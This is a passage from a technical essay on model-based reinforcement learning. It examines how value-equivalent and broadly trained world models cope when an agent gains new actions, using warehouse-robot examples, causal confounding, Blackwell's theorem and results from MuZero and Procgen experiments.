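Since 4.5 is more than zero, the robot opens the valve at every opportunity and earns 4.5 points on average. A robot whose model kept the distinction opens the valve only when the tank is empty and earns an average of $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 0 = 9.5$ points.

The merged model's prediction of 4.5 is perfectly accurate as an average, so more valve data won't improve it. What the robot loses by the merger depends on how often the tank is full:

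| Share of time full | Merged prediction for opening | Merged model's choice | Points earned with merged model | Points earned with distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | Always open | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 4.5 | Always open | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 20% | −12 | Never open | 0 | 8 |
| 50% | −45 | Never open | 0 | 5 |

If $q$ is the share of time the tank is full, the merged prediction is $10 - 110q$, which is negative when $q$ exceeds 1/11 (about 9%). The loss from merging is greatest there, at roughly 9 points per opportunity. When the tank is almost never full, merging loses very little, and a designer might reasonably accept it if the penalty for a flood were smaller.

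The merged prediction also depends on how the engineers gathered the data. If they tested the valve only in a week when the tank was full half the time, the model would predict −45, and the robot would never open the valve, even after the tank was again empty 95% of the time. A model that distinguishes a full tank from an empty one makes a separate prediction for each, so a change in how often the tank is full doesn't make those predictions wrong.

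Engineers can repair the merger if the gauge is still visible in the camera images. They would have to retrain the part of the network that turns images into states, with valve rewards in the loss, not just add an output for the valve. The problem is worse for an agent that stored its experience only as compressed states, because its records no longer contain the gauge.

A model that keeps the distinction still needs relevant data. If the robot opens the tank at 20 random times, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that the tank is empty every time. The robot would then have no example of what happens when it opens a full tank, even if its model tracks the gauge perfectly. It could learn the difference from later examples without rebuilding its representation of the warehouse, but someone would have to flood the aisle to produce those examples or supply the knowledge in another way.

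### How predictions for old actions become wrong

A new action can also make the model wrong about actions it seemed to predict well. Suppose the robot stands beside a full tank with two steps left in its shift. It can leave on a delivery worth 3 points after discounting, or wait one step and then open the valve if staff have drained the tank by then, which happens with probability 0.6. The discount factor is 0.9. Waiting is an old action with thousands of recorded examples.

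Before the upgrade, a robot beside the tank with one step left could earn nothing more, so the value was 0 whether the tank was full or empty. The value of waiting was therefore the same whatever a model predicted about the tank. With the valve command, an empty tank is worth 10 points at the last step, while a full one is still worth 0 because the robot can leave the valve closed. The table compares three models that all have the correct rewards for opening the valve.

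| Model's chance that a full tank drains during the wait | Old value of waiting | New value of waiting | Choice after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (true) | 0 | 5.4 | Wait |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Leave on the delivery |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | Wait |

Before the upgrade, all three models were equally good for planning. Now a robot that plans with the model in which the tank never drains leaves to make the delivery for 3 points, when waiting is worth an expected 5.4. If the delivery were worth 7 points, a robot that plans with the model in which the tank always drains would make the mistake instead, staying beside the tank for an expected 5.4.

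So even a perfect model of the valve's own effects, attached to the old model, wouldn't guarantee a good plan. A standard identity shows where the errors enter. In the form that Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, give, it reads

$$J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^\pi}\!\left[\, r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \left( \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\,\hat V^\pi(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat p}\,\hat V^\pi(s') \right) \right].$$

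$J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total of discounted rewards. A hat marks the model's version of a quantity, so $\hat V^\pi$ is the policy's value function according to the model. The weighting $d^\pi$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state taking each action. Errors in the transition probabilities matter only through $\hat V^\pi$, so an error about whether the tank is full or empty contributes nothing as long as both states have the same value. For the model in which the tank never drains, the bracket for waiting rises from 0 to $0.9 \times (6 - 0) = 5.4$ when the agent gains the valve command.

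A new action can also change how much each of the model's errors matters. A robot that can open the valve has a reason to spend time near the tank, where it may have few records. The more often it goes there, the more the model's errors about that area matter.

There is also a limit on how large these errors can get. Grimm, Barreto and Singh, in *Approximate Value Equivalence* (2022), let a model's Bellman updates be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ for the functions in $\mathcal{V}$. With the policies held fixed, the updates for another set $\mathcal{V}'$ are then wrong by at most

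$$\epsilon + 2\gamma\,\beta(\mathcal{V} \,\|\, \mathcal{V}'),$$

where $\beta$ takes each function in $\mathcal{V}'$, measures its greatest difference in any state from the closest function in $\mathcal{V}$, and reports the largest result. (This is the version for updates that look one step ahead.)

In the waiting example, the old function gives 0 to both tank states and the new one gives 10 and 0. Adding a constant to a function does not change the model's error in expected value, because every model's probabilities sum to one, so the closest permitted function gives 5 to both. The distance is 5, and with $\epsilon = 0$ the bound is $2 \times 0.9 \times 5 = 9$ points. A model that predicted a drained tank when the true tank always stayed full would reach this bound exactly. The bound applies to old actions under new values. It does not estimate the model's error about the valve itself, because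 it holds the policies fixed.

Repairing predictions for old actions can take less new data than learning to predict the effects of a new one. The robot's logs already record how often tanks drain while it waits, so the engineers only have to refit the model with a loss that reflects the new value function. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies reliance on a value function not known in advance as the main problem of value-aware training. It describes Farahmand's iterative version, which alternates between updating the values with the model and refitting the model to the latest values. An agent trained that way could adjust its old predictions after the upgrade without more experience of waiting, provided its stored observations still include the gauge. It would still need another source of information about the valve's effects.

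### When a new action does no harm

Many upgrades shouldn't break a decision-focused model at all. Proposition 1 of the 2020 paper shows that a model that passes for some policies and functions automatically passes for a much larger collection:

$$\mathcal{M}(\Pi, \mathcal{V}) = \mathcal{M}\left(\text{p-span}(\Pi) \cap \mathbb{\Pi},\ \text{span}(\mathcal{V})\right).$$

Here $\mathbb{\Pi}$ is the set of all policies, and $\text{span}(\mathcal{V})$ contains every weighted sum of the functions in $\mathcal{V}$. $\text{p-span}(\Pi)$ contains everything you can build by combining the policies in $\Pi$ with different weights in each state. For example, a model that passes for "always move forward" and "always turn" also passes for a policy that moves forward in the aisles and turns at the corners. To cover every policy the agent could follow with a given set of actions, it is enough to include,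 for each action, the policy that always takes it.

The extended list directly helps with new combinations of familiar actions. If shifting a pallet and driving through the gap are both familiar, the list already includes a policy that does one and then the other. The Bellman updates must also stay within $\text{span}(\mathcal{V})$. Otherwise, the model can be right about each step for the functions it trained on and still be wrong about the sequence. When that condition holds, naming the sequence as a new skill can't make a better plan possible, since the agent could always have taken the steps one at a time. A skill that completes both steps in less time can, because it changes what the agent can achieve.

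A decision-focused model can even have an advantage when the new action's effects depend only on distinctions it kept. Suppose the ten states consist of five positions, each with a full or an empty tank, and the robot gains a faster drive. The drive's effects depend on the robot's position, not on the water level. A merged model has five states, so a plain table for the new command has five rows with four free numbers each, 20 in all. A table that keeps the tank separate has the 90 free numbers calculated earlier. A broad model could avoid estimating most of the extra numbers if it had learned that driving and water levels are independent, but a table cannot represent this.

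Old predictions also remain valid if the new value function lies in the span of the functions used in training, because expectations are linear. If a model correctly predicts the expected values of $f_1$ and $f_2$ after an action, it also correctly predicts the expected value of $2f_1 - f_2$. If the model is imperfect, its errors can grow. Grimm and colleagues show in the 2022 paper that when the weights sum to one, the error is multiplied by at most the sum of their absolute values. For $2f_1 - f_2$ that sum is 3, so an error of 0.1 could become 0.3.

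Designers might prepare for unknown upgrades by training a model on many varied functions, hoping that future value functions will be close to their span, but this uses capacity. Grimm, Barreto and Singh tested models on the four-rooms grid, limiting the rank of each action's transition table and training on sets of randomly generated functions. Some of the most restricted models planned better when trained on a few functions than on many. A small model trained to fit many functions may have larger errors on all of them, including the ones needed now.

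### What proper value equivalence changes

Proper value equivalence, which tests only the policies' value functions, is easier to satisfy. Grimm et al. (2021) show that many models usually satisfy it even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. Training on more old policies therefore doesn't bring the model any closer to tracking the tank.

Their proof constructs such a model. It predicts the relevant part of the state correctly and sets the irrelevant part to the same value after every step. In the warehouse, this could be the model that sent the robot away from the tank too early, in which the robot moves normally and the tank is always full on the next step.

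Another example from the same paper shows how much an acceptable model can differ from the world. A cart circles three stops and earns one point whenever it leaves stop 1. Its only command is to move on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of the three stops are about 3.69, 2.99 and 3.32. In the model, the cart never moves and instead earns about 0.369, 0.299 or 0.332 points per step, depending on where it stands. With discounting, these rewards add up to the right values, so the model is properly value equivalent even though it is wrong about every movement.

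Suppose the cart gains a command to unload, which ends its run and earns 5 points at stop 1, 10 at stop 2 and none at stop 3. At stop 1, the best plan is to move on and unload at stop 2, for $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ points. In the model the cart can never reach stop 2, so a planner unloads immediately for 5. Even if the model predicts the rewards for unloading exactly, the plan fails because an old prediction about moving is wrong. Learned models can have this kind of error too. When Grimm and colleagues sampled paths from a properly value-equivalent model of the four-rooms grid, they found many diagonal moves that the real grid doesn't allow.

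Under the proper definition, too, adding policies to the set can only disqualify models. An optimal plan is still guaranteed only if the model has the right value for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues point out that leaving out even one policy can lose the guarantee, if it is the only optimal policy and the model gets its value wrong. In the ten-state example, a third command adds 58,025 policies that the old training left out. If the new command is worth using in at least one state, every optimal policy is among them.

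In practice, training covers far fewer than all policies. Grimm and colleagues linked MuZero's loss to proper value equivalence, but only for the policy that produced the data. To widen coverage, they had MuZero store some of its past policies with their estimated value functions, and they added a loss that trains the model to predict those values too. This somewhat improved the median score across 57 Atari games, in runs of 500 million frames. An agent could use the same method to keep its model accurate for more of its old behaviour, but the stored policies can't include a command the agent gained after storing them.

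## Does a broadly trained model already know what a new action does?

A decision-focused model can fail after an upgrade because the new action depends on something the model left out. The obvious remedy is to include everything a later decision might depend on. Theorems about the value of information support this remedy, but they concern knowledge of the current state and assume that the effects of actions are known. They don't cover a robot that knows everything about a pipe's current state but not what happens when it opens the valve.

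### The case for keeping every distinction

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gives an exact way to compare two sources of information without knowing what decision they will serve. An experiment here is any source of signals whose probabilities depend on an unknown state. An action is a list of losses, one for each possible state. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every set of actions, a decision maker can use it to achieve any expected losses achievable with the other.

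He compares this with a purely statistical condition. Write each experiment as a table with a row for each state and a column for each signal. Experiment $\mu$ is sufficient for experiment $\nu$ if

$$\nu = \mu Q$$

for some table $Q$ of random substitutions, whose rows each sum to one. In other words, someone who has the signals from $\mu$ can imitate those from $\nu$ without looking at the state again. Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, since its owner can imitate the other experiment and follow any rule designed for it. In 1951 he could prove the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

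A compressed record is therefore as good as the original for every decision only if the original signals can be imitated from it. A numerical example in QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* can be applied to warehouse shelves. Half the shelves are sound and half are weak. The camera image shows no sag, slight sag or clear sag, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a sound shelf and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for a weak one. A compressed record keeps only a label, which is "good" for no sag, "bad" for clear sag and decided by a coin toss for slight sag. The label is then "good" with probability 0.75 for a sound shelf and 0.25 for a weak one.

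Suppose a robot can put a light parcel on a shelf, which earns 1 point if the shelf is sound and loses 1 if it is weak. After an upgrade, the robot can also lift a heavy pallet onto the shelf, which earns 1 point if the shelf is sound and loses 4 if it is weak. The robot can always decline.

| Best expected points per shelf | Full record | Compressed record |
|---|---|---|
| Light parcel | 0.25 | 0.25 |
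| Heavy pallet | 0.10 | 0 |

Compression doesn't reduce the robot's average gain while it carries only parcels, because a slightly sagging shelf is 50% likely to be sound and placing parcels there gains nothing on average. A pallet is worth placing only if the shelf is at least 80% likely to be sound. A shelf with no sag in the image is 86% likely to be sound, but a shelf labeled "good" is only 75% likely to be, so a robot with the compressed record never places a pallet.

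Storing everything is expensive, and an efficient agent might seem to have no reason to do it. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, describes conditions under which even the most economical memory must be broad. He was correcting a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, whose title claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. In his version, a controller receives data $X$, stores a summary $M$, later receives more data $Y$, and then acts. $Y$ can be thought of as choosing which game the controller has to play. He assumes that:

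- the controller makes the best possible decision, in expected utility, whichever game it has to play;
- only $M$ carries information from $X$ forward to the decision;
- $M$ contains as little information as it can without making any decision worse;
- whenever two values of $X$ imply different probabilities for the system's state $S$, at least one game has a different best strategy for each.

Under these conditions, $M$ must be equivalent to $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities of the possible states given the data. If two values of $X$ imply the same probabilities, the same strategy is best for both, so storing the difference would waste memory. If they imply different probabilities, the controller must tell them apart in at least one game. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the best strategy is unique. Others have called this the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, according to *A Generalization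 of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later forum post.

If $Y$ is the news of an upgrade, the theorem strongly supports the modest claim about retained distinctions. Its last condition is hard to meet, though. For example, a designer who expects new lifting gear but no new paint sprayer can safely discard the colour of the walls. The theorem also describes an ideal memory, which self-supervised training may not produce. A broad model that represents the gauge imprecisely and a decision-focused model that tracks only the gauge can each lack information that the other has, in which case Blackwell's comparison ranks neither above the other.

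### Knowing the state but not the effect

The robot in the shelf example already had the loss for putting a pallet on a weak shelf, which was 4 points. Blackwell's framework requires this because it defines an action as a list of losses. Wentworth's controller also needs information about how its choices are scored in the game it is given. If nobody has ever put a pallet on a weak shelf, even a perfect record of every shelf's condition isn't enough to work out the loss.

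A broad model has to get that number from its training data, and video without recorded actions gives it only an average:

$$p(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. Suppose that in some situation someone opens a valve 20% of the time, and a pipe hisses 20% of the time. Opening the valve could be the only cause of the hissing, with a probability of hissing of 1 when the valve is opened and 0 when it stays shut. Opening it could also have no effect, with a probability of 0.2 either way. Or it could prevent the hissing, with a probability of 0 when the valve is opened and 0.25 when it stays shut. All three cases give an overall probability of 0.2, so a model can predict that probability perfectly without learning which case is true.

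This ambiguity disappears if the video shows a hand turning the valve, because the model can then learn what usually follows. But the person may have had a reason to turn it at that moment, which creates a different problem.

### Why every recorded opening was safe

Suppose the pressure behind a valve is low 70% of the time. Opening the valve is safe when the pressure is low and bursts a hose when it is high. The operators read a gauge that the camera doesn't show, and they open the valve only when the pressure is low, so every opening in the recordings is safe. A robot that can't see the gauge and opens the valve regardless will be safe only 70% of the time.

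Let $u$ be the pressure. Statisticians write $do(\text{open})$ when the agent opens the valve by its own choice, independently of $u$, as opposed to watching someone else choose. The two calculations are

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{open}) = \sum_u P(\text{safe} \mid \text{open}, u)\, P(u \mid \text{open}) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1,$$

$$P(\text{safe} \mid do(\text{open})) = \sum_u P(\text{safe} \mid \text{open}, u)\, P(u) = 1 \times 0.7 + 0 \times 0.3 = 0.7.$$

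The valve works the same way in both, and only the weights on low and high pressure differ. Pressure is a confounder, meaning it affects both the operators' choice and the result. If a safe opening earns 1 point and a burst hose loses 4, the model predicts a gain of 1 point per opening, but the robot loses 0.5 on average.

The model is still right about what happens when an operator opens the valve, so testing it on more recordings of the same operators wouldn't expose the error. What it learns depends on their habits:

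| Operators' chance of opening at low pressure | Operators' chance of opening at high pressure | Safe share of recorded openings | Safe share if the robot opens regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| 60% | 20% | 87.5% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a similar error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, so the expert always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results predicts a prize after either choice, but an agent that doesn't know where the prize is will find it only half the time.

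Their main concern is an agent that mistakes its own choices for evidence. After choosing box 1, it reasons that an expert would have chosen box 1 only if the prize were there. They call this a self-delusion and treat it as a separate problem from confounding in observational data. In the two-box game, however, the agent makes the same mathematical error as in the valve example, using $P(u \mid a)$ where it should use $P(u)$.

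The error can also persist over many decisions. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert playing five slot machines. One machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert played the best one 60% of the time. They had an agent imitate the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. When the agent treated its own past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three. Three runs of each method are too few to show how common the problem is.

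### When the gauge is visible

Moving the camera to show the gauge reveals the hidden cause. The model can now learn that opening the valve is safe when the pressure is low. It still has no example of the valve being opened at high pressure, because the operators never tried it.

| | Operators open only at low pressure | Operators sometimes open at high pressure too |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge hidden | Model predicts 100% safe; the truth for the robot is 70% | Prediction depends on the operators' habits |
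| Gauge visible | Model is right at low pressure and has no data at high pressure | Model can learn the right answer at both pressures |

When the gauge is visible, data are missing for one action in one kind of state. Yu's theorem describes this case, because the recordings are equally consistent with a burst hose and a safe opening.

Hidden causes and missing coverage need different remedies. If the gauge is visible, a few openings at high pressure would fill the gap in the data. They would also burst hoses, which is presumably why no operator made them. A hidden cause is harder to fix. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem they study would remain even if the demonstrations contained every possible sequence of actions and results, because the expert's hidden information would still have influenced the expert's choices.

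The robot can make good decisions without filling every gap in its knowledge. If it can see the gauge, it can avoid bursting a hose by copying the operators and opening the valve only at low pressure. The missing knowledge matters when the new action might be most valuable in situations where people avoided it.

### What can narrow the gap

Broad data sets usually include recordings of many people with different habits. A newcomer who opens the valve without looking at the gauge provides the data the robot needs, but mixing such recordings with those of careful operators only partly corrects the error. Suppose half the recordings show careful operators, who always open the valve at low pressure and never at high, and half show newcomers, who open it half the time whatever the pressure. In the combined data, 87.5% of all openings are still safe. A model would have to tell the two groups apart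 to recover the true figure of 70%.

Rich observations also help because, as Ortega and colleagues note, the hidden factor matters less when the observations effectively reveal it. If the hose trembles under high pressure, camera images of the hose also reveal the pressure. Breadth can improve effect accuracy indirectly here, because a broad model may have kept information about the trembling even though no one knew it would be useful.

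Finally, the laws of physics are the same in every warehouse, so a model trained on many other warehouses can predict by analogy. *What Should a Robot Dream About?*, an essay by a doctoral researcher who trains robot world models, makes a related argument about new robot bodies. Knowledge in a world model should carry over to a new body more easily than knowledge in a policy, because a slightly longer arm changes the robot's motion only slightly but might completely change the best way to use the arm. The author calls this a conjecture that the field hasn't tested at scale. The argument relies on the same kind of smoothness that Chandak and colleagues assume for actions, and it has the same limits.

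### Learning how to find out

Passive data might teach an agent how to find out what a new action does, even if they can't teach it the answer. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert working with five variables, A to E, whose links changed in every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

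In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the tests, E depended mainly on influences that passed through D, and the network had to discover this by experimenting. It earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than did simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, the network correctly tested groups of variables that it had never seen the expert test.

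Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Across the four worked examples in its prompt, only two of these properties ever mattered. The model could still solve episodes in which the third mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

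These results are encouraging, but the network's situation was easier than a robot's after an upgrade. The network already had a command for setting D and had seen the expert use it many times, so only the effect was new. The variables formed small systems without feedback loops. Mistakes also did no lasting damage, whereas a robot that can't see the pressure gauge has a 30% chance of bursting a hose each time it tests the valve.

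The findings are consistent with Ortega and colleagues' conclusion that demonstrations alone are not generally enough to train an agent to imitate an expert. In their two-box game, the expert acts on private information that never appears in the data, whereas in the five-variable task the expert gets the information by experimenting, and the data contain every experiment and its result. Operators who silently read a hidden gauge are like the expert in the two-box game. If they instead opened the valve slightly and watched the hose before going further, a model could learn the test as well as the decision.

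### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one. This result seems to offer a more direct argument that capable agents already have the knowledge they need.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A goal can consist of up to $n$ sub-goals in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Then, if $n$ is greater than one, an observer can work out a model $\hat P$ from the agent's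 choices alone, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

$P_{ss'}(a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. In the proof, an observer offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and infers from each choice which goal the agent is more likely to achieve. With enough choices, the observer can estimate $P_{ss'}(a)$.

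For an agent that is optimal on goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the bound is 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5 and about 0.02 when it is 0.01. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might know nothing about this transition. Even a very capable agent's model could therefore leave out a rare burst hose. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices, even when they are optimal.

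They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models still had low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model trained to simulate software agents' environments, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't see the full state. *What Should a Robot Dream About?* objects that having a world model is very different from having one accurate enough to plan new behaviour.

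The theorem's most important limitation for action expansion is that it assumes a fixed set of actions. An agent that can achieve every goal with five commands must have a model of those five, but the theorem doesn't show that it knows what a sixth does. Applied to the enlarged set, the theorem implies that the agent can't be good at the full range of new goals until it has learned the sixth command's effects.

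Richens and colleagues also point out that a model can keep every distinction and predict every old action correctly but still be wrong about a new one. Suppose two variables change in the same time step, such as the pressure in a pipe and the needle on its gauge. An agent can plan perfectly with its old actions if it knows the joint probabilities of the two variables, even if it doesn't know which causes the other. If it then gains the ability to push the needle by hand, it needs to know whether this would lower the pressure. Almost any set of joint probabilities is compatible with either answer.

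### How much a broad model knows about each kind of action

A broadly trained model that takes actions as input may already be able to predict the result of a new combination of existing actions, if it has learned what each action does in the states the sequence passes through. A passive video model can't make this prediction because it doesn't take actions as input.

When an action becomes newly controllable, a broadly trained model has probably already seen what the action can do, which is an advantage over a model that discarded those details. It still needs action grounding. Data from the robot's own trials can correct the 100% estimate if the trials are chosen without regard to the pressure. From more recordings of careful operators, now with each command labelled, the robot will learn which command opens the valve, but its estimate of the risk will not change.

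The effects of an unprecedented action are the hardest for a broad model to predict, and those of an unused action are hardly easier unless they appear in the data under another name. The model may have kept the facts that determine the outcome, but it has little or no direct evidence of the outcome, so the agent would need a safe experiment or reliable information from someone else before relying on the prediction.

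## What happened when model-based agents were tested outside their training conditions?

Most experiments that tested agents outside their training conditions changed the policy, the layout of the environment or the reward, but kept the agent's actions the same. They are still relevant when an agent gains new actions, because a robot that becomes able to open a valve will follow new policies and spend time in new places. But an agent that can handle a new maze layout may still fail when it has to use a new action.

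### When the agent follows a different policy

MuZero's training corrects its model only for the moves the agent made. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well such a model predicts the results of other moves. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and fully visible to the agent, so chance and hidden information can't explain the errors they found.

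For a sequence of $h$ actions starting at time $t$, they compared the rewards that really follow, $r$, with the rewards that the model predicts, $\hat u$:

$$\left|\, \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat u_{t+k} \,\right|.$$

The models did best on the agent's own behaviour policy, with errors close to zero over short horizons. The errors grew as the horizon lengthened towards the number of steps used in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data.

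He et al. then tested the model on every action sequence of a fixed length, including ones no sensible player would choose. In Cart Pole, where each step is a push to the left or right, there are $2^8 = 256$ sequences of eight actions. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer during training, possibly because the policy became more predictable.

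They also used models saved early in training to evaluate policies that the same agents learned later, and the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Such errors are a problem for planning because a search can't identify a better policy if the model gives it the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the rewards of two policies to differ much.

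The policy changed in these tests, while the layout, the reward and the action set stayed the same. The errors alone don't count against decision-focused training, because a broad model trained on the same games would also have few examples of unlikely moves, and He and colleagues didn't train one for comparison. They suggest that losses based on reconstructing observations or predicting future hidden states might generalize better when data are scarce, because these losses give the model more to learn from, but they leave this for later research.

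### Why a search may never try the new action

MuZero plays well despite these errors, partly because of its policy prior, the learned policy that determines which moves the search tries first. To find out how much the model contributes without this prior, He and colleagues replaced it with one that gives all actions equal weight. They also replaced the learned value estimates at the ends of the search tree with random play inside the model.

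In Cart Pole, search without the prior worked to some extent, but far less well than the same search with the true rules of the environment. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. With the prior restored, search did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest that the prior helps by steering the search towards action sequences for which the model's predictions are more accurate.

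They didn't add any actions, so the consequence for an upgrade is an inference. A prior that keeps the search where the model is accurate will also tend to keep it away from an action that the agent has never used. At each point in the tree, MuZero tries the action with the highest score

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, $Q$ is the action's estimated value, $\pi_\theta$ is the prior, and $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action from that point. The factor $c$ is about 1.25 in a short search.

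Suppose the search has made 49 visits. A familiar action with a prior of 0.5 and 20 visits gets a bonus of $1.25 \times 0.5 \times 7/21 \approx 0.21$. An untried action with a prior of 0.001 gets $1.25 \times 0.001 \times 7 \approx 0.009$. MuZero scales its values to between 0 and 1, so the search will skip the untried action unless its initial value estimate is about 0.2 higher than the familiar action's.

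This applies most directly to an unused action, because the network already had an output for it and learned to make that output small. If engineers add a new output, its prior is untrained and they have to choose a starting value. Giving all five actions an equal prior of 0.2 would raise the untried action's bonus to $1.25 \times 0.2 \times 7 = 1.75$, enough to make the search try it. But the search would then rely on the model's prediction for an action the model has no data on. MuZero adds random noise to the prior during learning, so the agent would probably try the action eventually and could then correct both the prior and the model.

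### New levels of familiar games

The best-known test of a decision-focused model with broader training added is *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021). It used Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games whose levels are generated by a program. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames and then played levels they had never seen. The new levels had different layouts and appearances, but the rules, reward and actions stayed the same.

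They kept MuZero's usual objective and added one of three self-supervised losses:

- Reconstruction makes the model redraw the image from its hidden state.
- A contrastive loss makes it tell the observation that really follows from unrelated ones.
- A self-predictive loss makes it predict its own future hidden states. TD-MPC2's training includes a term of the same type.

The scores below run from 0 for the lowest possible result in a game to 1 for the highest, averaged over the games.

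| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a value-equivalent model, used only as extra training | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with the contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with the self-predictive loss | 0.64 |

All three losses helped, and with the contrastive loss MuZero matched the plain version's final score using only a third of the frames. The difference between 0.63 and 0.64 means little, since each figure comes from three training runs. The benefit also depended on varied data, as self-supervision barely improved the results with ten training levels but improved them substantially with 100 or more.

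To look for the cause, Anand and colleagues trained a separate network to redraw the screen from MuZero's hidden states, without letting its training alter those states. In the game Chaser, plain MuZero encoded the exact position of the player's character in the current frame but lost it when predicting future frames. The version trained with reconstruction tracked the character over several steps.

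The character's position clearly matters to the player's decisions, so losing it goes beyond the harmless forgetting that value equivalence permits. Anand and colleagues suggest that even task-relevant dynamics may be hard to learn from rewards alone in varied environments. Their pictures cover only two games, but they are fairly direct evidence that broader training can help a model retain useful distinctions.

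The three losses might rank differently after an upgrade. Reconstruction gave the smallest improvement on new levels, but it is the only loss that requires the hidden state to contain enough information to redraw a water gauge. Anand and colleagues also added a penalty for the worst error at any pixel, so that the network couldn't do well by getting only the easy parts of the image right. For a gauge covering nine pixels, such a penalty could determine whether the model keeps the water level. A self-predictive model can achieve a low loss without representing the gauge, and nothing in Procgen favors a model that does represent it.

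A more recent experiment also changed the environment but kept the available actions the same. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4's predictions in parts of Minecraft for which the model had never received action labels.

### New rewards for the same robot arm

Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on Meta-World, which has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. After training on either 10 or 45 tasks, the agents faced tasks with new reward functions but the same commands for the arm. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded without further training and after 10 million steps of practice on the new tasks.

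| Agent | 10 training tasks: at once | 10 training tasks: after practice | 45 training tasks: at once | 45 training tasks: after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 6.8 | 80.1 | 10.8 | 78.1 |
| MuZero | 26.5 | 94.1 | 17.7 | 76.7 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 25.0 | 97.5 | 18.5 | 81.7 |

Reconstruction made almost no difference without practice. After practice, the agents with reconstruction succeeded more often, by 3.4 and 5.0 percentage points. Anand and colleagues nevertheless conclude that self-supervision brought no benefit in this phase, based on cumulative regret, which adds up the agent's shortfall over the whole practice period. An agent that learns more slowly at first can finish with a higher success rate and still have no advantage on that measure.

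They offer four possible reasons why so little carried over to the new tasks:

- The training data came from agents pursuing the old tasks, so the model may never have seen what the new tasks required.
- Training on the old rewards may have made the model over-represent whatever those tasks needed. Value-equivalent models might therefore be a poor choice for new tasks.
- The agent had to discover what the new reward was, even if it already understood how the arm moved.
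- It could see only 15 frames of history, which might be too few to work out the task.

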